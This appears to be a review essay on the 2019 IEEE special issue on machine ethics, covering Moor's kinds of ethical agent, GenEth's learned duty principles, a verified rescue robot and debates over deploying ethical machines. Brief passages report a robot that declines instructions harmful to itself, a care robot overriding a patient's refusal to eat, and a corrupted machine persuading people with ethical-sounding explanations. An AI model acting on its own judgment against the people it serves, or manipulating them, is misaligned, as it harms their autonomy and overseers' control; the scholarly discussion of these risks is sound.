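# "Machine Ethics: The Design and Governance of Ethical AI and Autonomous Systems": the 2019 Proceedings of the IEEE special issue

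## The special issue and its definition of an ethical machine

Machine ethics is the study of how to build machines that themselves behave ethically, such as a care robot that can tell when to remind a patient about medicine and when to leave the patient alone. The *Proceedings of the IEEE* published a special issue on the subject in March 2019. The *Proceedings* is a monthly journal of surveys for a broad engineering readership, published by the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, an international professional association that also writes technical standards. The issue had four guest editors: Alan Winfield, a roboticist at the University of the West of England in Bristol; Katina Michael of Arizona State University, who works on the social effects of technology; Jeremy Pitt, an engineer at Imperial College London; and Vanessa Evers of the University of Twente, who studies how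 people and robots interact.

Winfield, Michael and colleagues (2019) introduce the issue with *Machine Ethics*, which defines the field, reviews the few ethical robots that then existed and proposes how to govern them. It is an editorial (volume 107, number 3, pages 509–517), and Winfield's university records it as "Not Peer Reviewed".

The editors attribute the issue's timing to a surge of public activity around AI and robotics. In 2016, the World Economic Forum at Davos took the "fourth industrial revolution" as its theme, the White House began a series of public workshops on AI, and a European Parliament committee published draft recommendations on civil law and robots. The editors count seven sets of ethical principles for AI in 2017 alone, including the Asilomar principles of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology. Canada published a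 national AI strategy early that year, and more than twenty other countries and groups of countries followed, with China's plan the most comprehensive.

Most of this activity concerned the conduct of people. Winfield and colleagues therefore divide the field into two branches. The larger, AI ethics or robot ethics, covers how developers, manufacturers and operators should behave so that their machines do little harm. The smaller, machine ethics, covers how the machines themselves can behave ethically. Winfield (2025) draws the same distinction in *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't*.

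The special issue covers both machines that follow ethical rules and the ethics and governance of the people who build them. It has seven research papers and two opinion pieces besides the introduction (*Special Issue IEEE*, 2019). Only two of the nine describe robots with ethical rules of their own. Anderson, Anderson and Berenz present an eldercare robot that learns its ethical principle from cases an ethicist has judged, and Bremner, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield present a robot that simulates the consequences of its actions before it moves. Cave, Nyrup, Vold and Weller ask what an ethical machine is and what risks come with building one. Adamson, Havens and Chatila survey the IEEE's own work on ethics, while Spiekermann, Korunovska and Langheinrich question 124 engineers about what helps and hinders them in designing for privacy and security. In the opinion pieces, Bonnefon, Shariff and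 Rahwan argue that engineers should care about the ethics of driverless cars, and Wallach and Marchant propose committees to coordinate the governance of AI and robotics.

The remaining two papers show the range of work the editors included. Ema and ten colleagues in Japan study a case of "flaming", a burst of online hostility, over fan fiction, whose legal position in Japan is ambiguous. They use it to clarify notions of privacy and to draw lessons for governing AI where communities hold conflicting values. Robertson, Abbas, Alici, Munoz and Michael work through the design of an endoscopic capsule, a device for diagnosis and drug delivery inside the body. They bring in ethics through co-design, aiming to reduce the risk to the end user.

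The editors take their working definition from the computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson. In 2006, the Andersons wanted a machine that "is guided by an acceptable ethical principle or set of principles" when it chooses between courses of action. In the editors' paraphrase, an ethical rule or set of rules guides the machine in deciding how to act in a given situation. The paraphrase omits the word "acceptable", so a machine that follows a bad ethical rule still qualifies as ethical.

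The definition covers software and robots that respond to their inputs without direct human control. A person usually monitors these machines and can step in, an arrangement the editors prefer to call "supervised autonomy". Their criterion is that the system, not the supervisor, makes the low-level decisions.

### Moor's four kinds of ethical agent

The editors take a finer scale from James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College, who published it in 2006. Moor, in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), explains the kinds for general readers, with examples:

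- An ethical impact agent is any machine whose effects people can judge ethically. A digital watch is one if it gets its owner to appointments on time.
- An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations built into its design, usually for safety or security. A cash machine must pay out the right sum, and a cockpit alarm must warn the pilot of a collision course.
- An explicit ethical agent can process ethical information about a variety of situations and work out a reasonable resolution when principles conflict. Moor's illustration comes from fiction: Isaac Asimov's robots, which consult three built-in laws before they act.
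- A full ethical agent makes ethical judgements, can often justify them, and has consciousness, intentionality and free will. Normal adult humans are the prime example.

The special issue covers implicit and explicit ethical agents. The editors argue that nearly every real AI system is already an ethical impact agent, whether it recommends loans, sets welfare payments or advises on prison sentences. They also argue that designers should make all such systems at least implicit ethical agents.

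The editors also warn that the steps on Moor's scale are not equal. To turn an impact agent into an implicit one, designers look for the harm it could do and redesign it to do less, which is a relatively small step. An explicit agent must apply ethical rules while it acts, and by 2019 the editors counted only five experimental demonstrations, all in laboratories. They see a "huge gulf" between explicit and full ethical agents. A full agent would need consciousness, intentionality and free will, and almost certainly artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with something like the breadth of human competence. A few working explicit agents therefore don't indicate that full ones are near. Winfield had described the same uneven scale in Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (2015), where he called his own robot an "ethical zombie" because hard-coded rules compel its decisions and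 it cannot justify them afterwards.

### Two senses of "ethical"

*Motivations and Risks of Machine Ethics* (Cave, Nyrup and colleagues, 2018), a paper in the issue, finds an ambiguity in Moor's scale. In "implicit ethical agent", "ethical" means in accordance with ethics, the opposite of "unethical". A cash machine that treats its users honestly is ethical in this sense, and one that steals their bank details is unethical. In "explicit ethical agent", "ethical" means having to do with ethics, the opposite of "amoral". A car with a seat belt is amoral in this sense because it does no reasoning about what its safety features should be.

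Cave and colleagues therefore replace the single scale with two separate properties. A machine is ethically aligned if its behaviour is ethically desirable or at least acceptable, by which they mean that it preserves, and ideally furthers, the interests and values of the people it affects. The other property is a capacity for ethical reasoning. The cash machine shows that a machine can be aligned without this capacity. A machine might also reason about ethics and reach appalling conclusions. Machine ethics in the narrow sense tries to make machines better aligned by giving them ethical reasoning, which may not work. Without the word "acceptable", the editors' definition describes ethical reasoning but does not require alignment.

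Cave and colleagues judge how far a machine engages in ethical reasoning by how difficult an ethical problem it solves, given its inputs and resources. This measure yields a spectrum with no sharp boundary. They do not count every decision with ethical consequences, because nearly every machine would then qualify. For example, they imagine a monitor that watches patients through a camera, infers their blood sugar from the video and offers insulin when the level reaches a set threshold. Lives may depend on the monitor, but the hard problem it solves is the factual one of inferring blood sugar from video. A single unambiguous rule that someone else wrote settles the ethical problem. By contrast, the Andersons' healthcare robot has to infer from examples when the duty to protect a patient's health should override the duty to respect the patient's autonomy.

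In *On the distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agency*, Dyrkolbotn, Pedersen and Slavkovik (2018) want a boundary between the two kinds of agent, but they think Moor put it in the wrong place. They object that he separates the two by their internal logic, which doesn't help a regulator faced with complex and opaque systems, and that he doesn't make clear what "ethical" means. They start instead from the concrete expectations that people have of a machine, and judge the machine from outside. On their account, an implicit agent meets an expectation because it cannot violate it, so a toaster that electrocutes someone has malfunctioned rather than attempted murder.

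An explicit agent has to satisfy two conditions. Some theory of ethical action must partly predict what the machine does, better than any rival theory, and it must be impossible to guarantee that the machine will always act as that theory recommends. Suppose a robotic floor cleaner works near a toddler at the top of some stairs. If its maker can prove that it will never push the child down the stairs, the cleaner is an implicit ethical agent. If it generally avoids doing so by weighing the consequences, but no proof is possible, it is an explicit ethical agent. A push by an explicit agent could be a wrong choice, while a push by an implicit agent could only be a fault.

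They express the contrast in set theory. Of all the actions open to a machine at a given moment, *P* is the set that an outside ethical standard permits, *M* is the set that the machine treats as permitted, and *C* is the set that would be evidence of a malfunction. In an implicit agent, *M* lies wholly inside *P*, and everything outside *M* belongs to *C*. In an explicit agent, at least one action must lie outside both *P* and *C*, which means the machine can do wrong without malfunctioning. No machine can meet both requirements in the same situation, because in an implicit agent any action outside *P* is also outside *M* and therefore counts as a malfunction.

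This result casts doubt on Winfield and colleagues' claim in the introduction that all five demonstrated robots are "certainly implicit and, arguably, explicit ethical agents". They cite Dyrkolbotn and colleagues as evidence that the distinction is controversial, but do not answer their argument. Winfield's own robots steer another robot, which stands in for a person, away from a "hole" in the laboratory floor. They score each possible action for danger and take the least dangerous. Dyrkolbotn and colleagues hold that a machine which merely picks the best outcome from a table of numbers is only an implicit agent. Sharkey (2017), in *Can we program or train robots to be good?*, reaches the same verdict using Moor's own criteria, because the hole-avoiding robots handle only one situation and cannot justify what they do, and so resemble Moor's cash machine.

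The test that Dyrkolbotn and colleagues propose requires explicit ethical agents to be unpredictable. If an engineer proved that a robot would always keep to its ethical rules, the robot would therefore count as implicit rather than explicit. This conflicts with the editors' aim of ethical robots whose decisions engineers can verify. Cave and colleagues' spectrum avoids the conflict, since a machine can solve a difficult ethical problem predictably. Philosophers have not settled the matter since. Czyszczoń (2025), in *Artificial intelligence as a moral agent*, still places most current AI among the implicit agents, arguing that its moral behaviour consists of hard-coded safety constraints. That description fits a collision-avoidance system better than it fits the large language models that Czyszczoń also discusses, which are trained on text to produce text.

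### The "safety plus" objection

A blunter criticism is that a robot which keeps people out of holes is just a safer robot. The editors report that critics would call such machines "safety plus" rather than "ethical". *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (van Wynsberghe and Robbins, 2018) makes this criticism most fully. It points out that lawn mowers have guards and lift doors have sensors, and that before machine ethics nobody had thought of using moral reasoning to make dangerous equipment safe. It argues that machine ethicists must either show what makes their machines moral and not merely safe, or stop calling them moral.

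Winfield and colleagues answer with a thought experiment. Laid out in steps, it runs:

1. You see a child, perhaps engrossed in her phone, about to walk into a large hole in the pavement, and you stop her.
2. Your act keeps her safe, but it is also a moral act. You anticipated the consequences of her inattention and acted to prevent them, out of care for her.
3. What makes such an act ethical is the intention behind it.
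4. A robot has no intentions of its own. The people who designed it meant well, however, and the editors call the robot "an instantiation of those good intentions".
5. So a robot that prevents the fall is ethical, and not merely safe.

Winfield makes the same argument, almost word for word, under his own name in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), a joint reply to van Wynsberghe and Robbins.

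The argument is weakest where it transfers the designer's intention to the robot, though few people would dispute what it says about the bystander. The designers of the seat belt foresaw that people would crash, wanted to protect them, and built a device that does so. If a machine is ethical because it embodies its designers' good intentions, then the seat belt is ethical too, and so are the guard on a lawn mower and the sensor in a lift door. The editors could accept this, but "ethical" would then mean only what it means for a cash machine, and the critics never denied that robots could be ethical in that sense.

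Alternatively, the editors could appeal to the second step and say that the robot, unlike the seat belt, anticipates what will happen to a particular person and intervenes. This difference is real, but it makes the designer's intention irrelevant and is mostly a difference in factual reasoning. The hard part for the robot is predicting where the person will walk. It is given the rule that falling into a hole is bad, just as the insulin monitor is given its threshold.

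Ben Byford, one of Winfield's co-authors on the joint reply, doubts the transfer for another reason. If a machine's behaviour comes from machine learning, its workings may be too opaque for anyone to find out what it "intends", whether or not the designer meant well.

Other contributors to the same reply give better examples of how ethics and safety can differ. Fabio Fossa imagines a patient of sound judgement who decides to stop eating, and a care robot that keeps feeding her. The robot does her no physical harm but arguably wrongs her. The Andersons describe a robot that pushes a child over, causing some harm, to keep the child from running in front of a speeding car. Winfield's robots can do something similar, since they may collide with a person to prevent a fall into a hole. But they only weigh one physical danger against another, whereas Fossa's robot would have to weigh the patient's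 health against her right to decide.

The editors settle for a weaker claim. They quote a comment on Winfield's first ethical robots by a philosopher whom Winfield's 2015 article names as Rebecca Reilly-Cooper. She reasons that any plausible moral theory gives at least some weight to an action's consequences, so a robot that estimates consequences and acts on them is "capable of attending to one kind of moral consideration". This does not mean the robot can choose the right action all things considered, and the editors do not say that it can. The weaker claim does not rely on borrowed intentions. It excludes the seat belt, which does not detect where its wearer is heading, but probably not the cockpit alarm that warns of a collision course, which Moor counted as an implicit ethical agent.

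## Two ethical robots from the issue, and how such machines are tested

The special issue includes updates on two of the five experimental demonstrations that Winfield and colleagues knew of in 2019: GenEth, the Andersons' system for learning ethical principles, and the work of Winfield's laboratory on robots that keep a stand-in for a person out of danger. In one of the other three, Bringsjord and colleagues had a robot guard a prisoner of war and choose whether to answer an attack with violence. In another, Briggs and Scheutz built a robot that declines instructions that would harm it. In the third, Shim, Arkin and Pettinatti built a robot that watches a patient talk with a healthcare adviser and speaks up, for instance when the adviser proposes a medicine the patient has reacted to before.

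The count depends on which machines qualify. In *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, the issue's paper on the second robot, Bremner, Dennis and colleagues recognise only GenEth, the prison guard and their own group's machines. The editors leave out Ronald Arkin's earlier "ethical governor", software that vetoes an autonomous weapon's unlawful strikes, because Arkin had not tested it on real robots. In *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, Dennis and Fisher (2018) note that the governor is generally credited as the first implementation.

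### A principle learned from cases

GenEth is a program that infers a general ethical principle from an ethicist's answers to particular dilemmas. Its moral theory comes from the philosopher W. D. Ross, who argued in 1930 that people have several duties, each binding unless another overrides it. Ross's followers never gave a rule for deciding which duty takes precedence. Anderson and Anderson (2015), in *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems*, propose inferring the rule from cases on which ethicists agree, and think machines should not make the decision where ethicists disagree.

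The details are in Anderson and Anderson (2014), in *GenEth*. An action is a list of whole numbers, one per duty, positive if the action satisfies the duty and negative if it violates it. A case compares two actions: the program subtracts the scores of the worse action from those of the better one. A principle is a set of alternative clauses, each of which sets a minimum for every difference. Action *a*₁ is preferable to action *a*₂ if

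(Δ*d*₁ ≥ *v*₁,₁ and … and Δ*d*ₘ ≥ *v*₁,ₘ) or … or (Δ*d*₁ ≥ *v*ₙ,₁ and … and Δ*d*ₘ ≥ *v*ₙ,ₘ)

where Δ*d*ᵢ is how much better *a*₁ does than *a*₂ on duty *i*, and each *v* is a minimum that the program has to learn.

The Andersons' example is a car that could take control from its driver. Three duties matter at first, in this order: preventing collisions, staying in lane and respecting the driver's autonomy.

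1. There is an object ahead, and the driver moves into a clear lane. Taking control scores (1, −1, −1) and leaving the driver in control scores (1, −1, 1). The ethicist prefers to leave the driver alone, so the case is (0, 0, 2). The program also stores the reverse, (0, 0, −2), as an example of a wrong preference.
2. The program starts from the most permissive principle, (−2, −2, −2), which accepts both examples. It raises the minimums until the wrong one fails, and (−2, −2, −1) is enough.
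3. In the next case the driver drifts in and out of the lane with nothing ahead. Taking control scores (1, 1, −1), leaving the driver alone scores (1, −1, 1), and the ethicist now prefers to take control. The case is (0, 2, −2) and its reverse is (0, −2, 2).
4. No single clause fits both cases. A clause loose enough to accept (0, 0, 2) and (0, 2, −2) would also accept the wrong preference (0, 0, −2). The program therefore adds a second clause and arrives at ((−2, −1, −1), (−2, 1, −2)).

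A minimum of −2 sets no limit here, since no difference can be lower. So the first clause accepts an action that is at most one point worse on lane-keeping and at most one point worse on autonomy. The second clause accepts any action that is better on lane-keeping, regardless of its effect on the driver's autonomy.

This technique, inductive logic programming, searches for logical rules that accept every right example and no wrong one. The Andersons chose it because it works with few examples and yields rules that people can read. They had also proved earlier that fixed weights for each duty could not capture how duties interact. When the robot acts, its makers can trace its choice to a clause in the rules and then to the cases from which that clause was learned.

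Later cases add more duties, such as the case of a driver speeding to a hospital, which adds the duties to keep to the speed limit and to prevent imminent harm. If the ethicist gives opposite verdicts on two cases with identical scores, the program detects the contradiction, and the ethicist has to add a duty or widen a scale. After six cases, the driving principle has five clauses, which together stop a driver from speeding unless it might save a life.

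The finished principle, learned from six cases, still has gaps. Suppose that one action scores a point lower than another on both lane-keeping and autonomy, and the same on everything else. Under one clause of the principle, the worse action counts as preferable, because the clause allows a shortfall of one point on each duty. Under another clause, the better action counts as preferable. The principle therefore ranks the two as equals, although one is better on both counts. This happens because the method favours principles no more specific than the cases require, and an extra case would close this gap. Winfield and colleagues raise the more general worry that a machine may learn a principle that is wrong, inadequate or merely simple, and then apply it in a context where it fails.

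### The eldercare robot

The Andersons first put such a principle into a Nao, a small humanoid robot, in 2010. By their account, an overseer told the robot when a medicine was due, how much harm a missed dose could do and how soon, and how much good the medicine would do and how soon that benefit would be lost. The robot used these figures to adjust the scores of its actions as the hours passed.

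In the issue, *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2018) describes a simulated and a real robot that work in a similar way. *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems*, a set of slides by Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, shows how the robot makes one decision. It has six possible actions: charge its battery, remind the patient about medicine, engage with the patient, warn the patient, notify an overseer, or look for a task. It tracks ten conditions, such as a low battery, a refused medicine or a patient who has not moved for a long time. It uses these to score each action on seven duties, including honouring commitments, staying ready for use and respecting the patient's autonomy.

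In the slides' example, "remind" is the only action that scores +1 on honouring commitments, and the other five score −1. Charging scores highest on readiness, looking for a task scores highest on the patient's good, and notifying the overseer loses two points on autonomy. The learned principle ranks "remind" first, so the robot reminds the patient. It scores and ranks the actions again as conditions change.

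Anderson and Anderson illustrate the changing scores with an imagined near-future robot in a care home. A resident who is busy talking puts off his medicine, and the robot accepts this because the delay does not yet matter much. When he ignores a second reminder and will soon be in pain without the medicine, the robot fetches a nurse.

### A robot that simulates before it acts

Bremner and colleagues write the robot's ethical rules by hand. They want its ethical reasoning to be proactive, so that the robot can act to prevent harm as well as veto bad actions. They also want people to be able to inspect the reasoning and engineers to be able to verify it. They use Asimov's three laws as the ethical code for their tests: a robot may not injure a human or allow one to come to harm through inaction; it must obey humans unless that conflicts with the first law; and it must protect itself unless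 that conflicts with the first two. They choose these laws because they are simple and well known, but do not consider them a workable code.

An ordinary robot controller turns goals into tasks and tasks into movements. The ethical layer sits between tasks and movements. It has a simulation module, a planner, a decision module and a recorder called the "ethical black box".

The simulation module predicts what would happen if the robot carried out each task the controller proposes. It uses a crude model of human behaviour, in which people walk in a straight line to an object, do not know which objects are dangerous, and stop when they come within half a metre of the robot. It predicts a person's destination by extending their line of travel and picking the object nearest that line. For each task, it then calculates how close the person and the robot would each come to danger, and how far the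 robot would end up from its objective.

If every proposed task leaves the person too close to danger, the planner adds three more tasks, each sending the robot to a different point on the person's predicted path. One is the earliest point the robot can reach in time, and the other two are further along.

The decision module then compares the tasks two at a time. It prefers the task that keeps the person further from danger. If the two tie, and a human has given an order, it prefers the task that better fulfils the order. If they still tie, it prefers the task that keeps the robot further from danger. Two tasks tie on a measure when both are good enough, for example when both keep the person more than 1.5 metres from the dangerous object. Choosing these thresholds is partly an ethical decision, because a larger threshold for its own safety would make the robot more self-protective.

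The laboratory's earlier robots added weighted scores into a single total. Bremner and colleagues abandoned this approach because the totals were hard to interpret and verify. Their new module applies logical rules to "beliefs", which are stored statements such as "the human is close to danger".

They ran five experiments in a 3 by 2.5 metre arena with two Nao robots, one of which stood in for a human. The arena held one object labelled dangerous and one labelled safe.

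| Experiment | Situation | What the ethical robot did |
|---|---|---|
| Self Preservation | The stand-in stays still; the robot's own goal is the dangerous object | Went to the safe object instead |
| Obedience | The same, but the stand-in has ordered the robot to the dangerous object | Went to the dangerous object |
| Save Human | The stand-in walks towards the dangerous object; the robot's goal is the safe one | Intercepted the stand-in, then went to the safe object |
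| Save Human and Obey | The stand-in walks towards the dangerous object and has ordered the robot there too | Intercepted the stand-in, then obeyed |
| Save Human with Supplementary Rules | As in Save Human, but the robot prefers to arrive early and wait | Intercepted the stand-in closer to the danger, standing on its path |

In "Save Human", the simulation module infers that the stand-in is heading for the dangerous object. The controller has proposed only the two objects as destinations, and going to either would leave the stand-in in danger, so the planner adds three interception points. Intercepting at the furthest would be too late to help. Either of the other two would keep the stand-in safe but bring the robot closer to danger than its threshold allows. With no order to obey, the robot chooses between them based on its own safety and picks the nearer point, which is further from the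 danger. Its predictions of walking times are slightly off, so it arrives from the side instead of in front, but it revises its plan about once a second and still intercepts the stand-in. Once the stand-in stops, the robot no longer classes it as in danger and walks on to the safe object.

Bremner and colleagues report a single trial of each experiment, which they call representative of several. They give no success rate, so the experiments show that the robot can do these things but not how reliably. The set-up also made the robot's task easier. Overhead cameras tracked both robots, and the ethical robot walked about twice as fast as the stand-in. The rescue worked because the stand-in was programmed to halt when another robot came near, whereas a person looking at a phone might walk round the robot.

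### What the verification proves

Five trials can't show that the decision module always applies its rules correctly, so Bremner and colleagues used formal verification, which checks by mathematical or exhaustive computer methods that a program always satisfies a stated property. Their tool, a model checker, gives the module every possible combination of inputs and checks what it chooses. They wrote one property for each of Asimov's laws. The property for the first law, for example, requires the module not to choose task 1 if task 2 would keep the human safer.

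When there were two tasks to choose from, the checker explored 1,192 states and confirmed each property in under a minute. With three tasks there were far more combinations, and the researchers stopped the run after a week.

They also found a case in which the module chose no task. The checker had supplied comparisons that are impossible in any real situation, such as task 1 beating task 2, task 2 beating task 3 and task 3 beating task 1, which leaves no best task. They therefore added the assumption that comparisons never form a cycle. All three properties then held for three tasks, in checks that covered 1,708,076 states and took 64 to 76 hours each. In a supplement, Bremner and colleagues argue informally that the assumption follows from ordinary facts about distance and time, provided that no two tasks have exactly the same value on any measure.

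Bremner and colleagues argue that three tasks are enough because the planner generates three. In "Save Human", however, the module had to compare five tasks, three from the planner and two from the controller. The properties concern pairs of tasks, so they probably hold for five as well, but the checker did not test that.

More importantly, the proof covers the choice the module makes given its beliefs, but not the beliefs themselves. If the simulation wrongly predicts that a person is heading for the safe object, the verified module will correctly conclude from that prediction that nobody needs help, and the person will walk into danger. Bremner and colleagues accept this limit and write that, in an unpredictable world, they can show only that the robot's actions "are taken for the right reasons".

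The other demonstrations share this weakness. Dennis and Fisher note that their case studies either used very simple methods to establish the facts or were given them in a convenient form. They add that simulation can predict collisions but not risks to a person's free will, and is unlikely to be enough for privacy within a family. A robot that weighed all three would need several ways of gathering evidence, and they call this a particularly under-explored part of the field.

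### Top-down and bottom-up

The two robots illustrate the two basic ways to build an ethical machine. Bremner and colleagues use the approach usually called top-down, programming ethical rules into the robot, and the Andersons use the bottom-up approach, letting the robot learn from examples.

The accepted manuscript of the introduction swaps these terms. Winfield and colleagues describe the top-down approach there as training a machine to recognise morally challenging situations, and the bottom-up approach as constraining it with predefined rules, so they conclude that GenEth is the only top-down system of the five. They credit the distinction to a 2005 paper by Allen, Smit and Wallach. Bremner and colleagues take it from a 2006 paper by the same three, but they use the terms in the usual sense and call GenEth bottom-up. Winfield co-wrote both the introduction and the Bremner paper, so the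 swap is probably a slip rather than a disagreement.

Bremner and colleagues prefer the top-down approach because its rules are easier to inspect and verify, but they grant that GenEth shows a bottom-up system can be transparent too. GenEth is also partly top-down, because the idea that ethics consists of duties to be weighed comes from Ross, and the program learns only how to weigh them. Allen and his co-authors called such mixtures "hybrid".

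### Moral and ethical Turing tests

Verification can show that a robot follows its ethical rules, but not that the rules are good. Asimov's laws passed Bremner and colleagues' checks, yet in their second experiment the robot following those laws moved towards danger because someone told it to. Some researchers have therefore proposed having people judge a machine's decisions, in a test modelled on Alan Turing's test for machine intelligence.

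Winfield and colleagues describe two such tests. In the comparative Moral Turing Test, which Allen, Varner and Zinser outlined in 2000, a judge sees pairs of actions, one by a human and one by a machine, and says which is less moral. The machine passes if the judge picks the human's action more often. Allen, Varner and Zinser recognized that this standard may be too low, because people often behave badly and would tolerate less harm from a machine than from one another.

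The Andersons' Ethical Turing Test instead uses ethicists as the standard. The ethicists choose what to do in a set of dilemmas, and the machine passes if a significant number of their answers match its own. The Andersons gave five ethicists 28 multiple-choice questions about medication reminders, patients who refuse treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. The ethicists agreed with GenEth's principles in 123 of 140 answers, or 88%. Individual ethicists' agreement ranged from 75% to 100%, and there was no question on which a majority disagreed with the system.

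The result is weaker than it looks. The ethicist who scored 100% belonged to the project and had supplied the judgements used to train the system. Without that ethicist, agreement falls to 95 of 112 answers, or 85%. About 60% of the questions were also training cases, where GenEth necessarily reproduces the verdicts it was given. Agreement on those questions shows that other ethicists share the project's judgements, but not that the learned principle extends to new cases.

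Most of the dispute was over whether a health worker should try again to change the mind of a patient who has refused treatment. Winfield and colleagues take this as support for their view that decisions hard for humans will be equally hard for machines. The Andersons conclude that an autonomous system is less likely to be used for such a sensitive question.

Thomas Arnold and Matthias Scheutz objected to the idea of such a test in 2016. According to the editors, they argued that it treats the machine as a black box, because it considers the machine's decisions and ignores the reasoning behind them. Arnold and Scheutz want verification instead, so that decisions are predictable, transparent and justifiable, and Winfield and colleagues "strongly agree".

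The objection is sound, but only as an argument against relying on the test alone. Verification checks the robot against a code, and somebody still has to judge the code. The Ethical Turing Test is a rough way to do that. The objection also applies less to GenEth than it would to most machines, because anyone who doubts one of GenEth's answers can read the clause that produced it.

A large language model has no such clause for examiners to inspect. It could answer the Andersons' 28 questions and generate a paragraph of reasons for each, but those reasons would come from the same network, and examiners who agreed with them still could not be sure that they had produced the answer. Bremner and colleagues thought it "virtually impossible" to extract the explanations they wanted from neural networks. The problem with training cases would also be harder to correct for. The Andersons could mark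 which questions had been among GenEth's training cases, whereas a published dilemma and the standard answers to it may appear anywhere in a language model's training text.

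## Whether machines should be given ethical decisions

Winfield and colleagues give different answers for implicit ethical agents, which designers build to avoid unethical outcomes, and explicit ones, which reason about ethics as they act. The editors think handing ethical decisions to machines needs much more care than handing over the tasks people already give them, from washing clothes to flying airliners.

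"Machine Ethics: The Design and Governance of Ethical AI and Autonomous Systems" supports implicit agents without reservation, citing the damage that careless design had already done, such as biased decisions about people and chatbots that users goaded into offensive replies. The paper calls it "by no means clear" that anyone should build explicit agents, even if it is possible.

Winfield wrote in 2011 that robots could not be ethical. He then changed his mind, and in Robohub's *Ethical robots* (2013) he argued that the benefits of building ethical robots far outweighed the hazards. But by 2019, in the joint reply by Poulsen and colleagues, he doubted that it was wise to use explicit agents in the real world. He still valued the research as a way to find out whether a computer can model moral behaviour.

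### When a rule written in advance is not enough

Cave and colleagues make the best case for explicit agents, and they begin by granting that many machines do well without ethical reasoning. Factory robots, automated metro trains and cash machines behave acceptably because people thought about the ethics beforehand and built in the answer.

A complicated environment doesn't change this by itself. Cave and colleagues imagine a system that manages many intricate processes in an automated factory, where the only moral concern is that the machines must stop when a person walks onto the production floor. Detecting the person may be hard, but deciding what to do next is easy, and the designers can write a single rule for it.

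Ethical reasoning becomes important under what is termed "moral complexity", when human ethicists cannot state a general, fully specific principle for what to do and the possible situations are too varied for designers to list in advance. A care robot that must weigh a patient's health against the patient's autonomy can meet both conditions. Ethicists resolve such conflicts by judging each case in its context, and designers cannot foresee every combination of illness, medicine and mood.

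A situation can be morally complex even when no duties conflict. A robot that is unsure whether a patient has collapsed has to weigh the harm of a false alarm against the harm of a missed emergency. In other cases, it is hard to tell which features of a situation matter morally.

Cave and colleagues also argue that some machines will have to give ethical reasons. A system that only recommends patients for one cancer treatment can earn trust if fewer patients die or fall ill. But a system that manages all the treatment in a hospital has to decide which groups of patients come first, and people can't judge that choice by counting outcomes. They would want to hear the system's reasons and challenge them. Cave and colleagues add that these reasons must at least partly reflect how the machine reached its decision, or they are only "just-so" stories.

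### Keeping machines out of such situations

Machines face morally complex situations only if people put them there, so van Wynsberghe and Robbins propose restricting where unpredictable machines work. The designers of AlphaGo, Google's program for the board game Go, may not know its next move, but this raises no moral problem because the program only plays Go.

They also deny that machines will inevitably take on moral roles. Corti, an AI system that listens to emergency calls for signs of a heart attack, works where lives are at stake, but it only advises the human operator, who makes the decision. They do not want robots to police their owners either. If an elderly person asks a robot for a fourth glass of wine, it is unclear whether fetching it would be a misuse of the robot or good service. They conclude that policymakers should place a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly have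 ethical reasoning skills.

Sharkey also prefers to limit the use of robots. She accepts that trying to program ethics will teach researchers something about ethics, but thinks the responsible course is to keep robots out of roles that require moral understanding. Her examples include teaching, childcare, and even tending bar, where a robot would have to decide whom to stop serving.

Several of the machine ethicists in Poulsen and colleagues' reply think this underestimates the pressure to automate. Fabio Fossa objects that the Corti example proves little, because Corti was never meant to do the whole job. He considers driving a better test, since it calls for moral judgement when people do it. He sees three options for driverless cars: forbid them, build them and ignore the moral side of driving, or build them to be morally sensitive. He prefers the third, and thinks it naive to expect people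 to decide what to automate on purely moral grounds. The Andersons and Adam Poulsen point to the shortage of carers, which leaves some old people who want to stay at home with no trained person available.

Winfield agrees with the critics that explicit agents are not inevitable, but he calls their proposed moratorium premature because nobody had begun to develop such robots commercially.

Fossa is right about Corti, but his argument does not refute Sharkey's. Forbidding some uses is one of his own three options, and he argues only that it is unlikely, not that it would be wrong. The shortage of carers is a stronger point, but it shows that people need help, not that a robot can judge well when to override a patient. A robot could relieve part of the shortage by fetching, lifting and giving reminders under fixed rules, and it could leave the hardest decision to a nurse by calling one when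 a patient refuses treatment.

### Four risks of explicit agents

The editors base their caution on four risks that Cave and colleagues identify.

One risk is that the machine will fail or that someone will corrupt it. A machine that reasons soundly from false information makes bad decisions, for instance if a robot does not detect the people it should protect. The effects of an action in a complex social setting may also be too hard to compute, and developers may supply flawed principles or examples. A small mistake that affects few people when one human makes it could do serious harm if every car from a large manufacturer makes it. Machines also fail in ways that people don't expect and have not learned to manage.

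Malicious designers, hackers or coding errors could corrupt an ethical machine. Dieter Vanderelst and Winfield argue that ethical machines may be especially vulnerable, because the abilities that let a robot help people could also serve unethical ends. A corrupted machine that was good at explaining its actions in ethical terms might also persuade people to accept them.

Cave and colleagues respond to their own argument by saying that machines without ethical reasoning also fail and get hacked, and that ethical reasoning might make some machines more resilient. This is a fair answer to the worry about failure, because engineers can compare error rates with and without ethical reasoning. It is a weaker answer to Vanderelst and Winfield, who argue that the added abilities can themselves be misused.

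Ethical machines might also spread one set of values at the expense of others. Value monists believe that all moral values reduce to one, so for any two actions, either one is better or they are equally good. Value pluralists believe that some actions can't be ranked this way, because some values can't be measured against each other. If pluralists are right, some dilemmas have no correct answer. People facing such a dilemma make different choices, but a single algorithm in millions of machines would make the same choice each time, probably the one its programmers favoured. Cave and colleagues call this "value imperialism", and note that programmers could do it unintentionally.

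They also supply material for a reply. Societies already use courts, votes and public consultation to reach compromises that people accept despite deep disagreement, and could do the same for machines. Poulsen would instead let a care robot adapt to each patient's values, within limits that put safety first, and he reports a study with 102 participants that found such a robot acceptable. Adaptation reduces the uniformity, but somebody still has to set the limits, and the designers would already have decided against a patient who values independence above safety.

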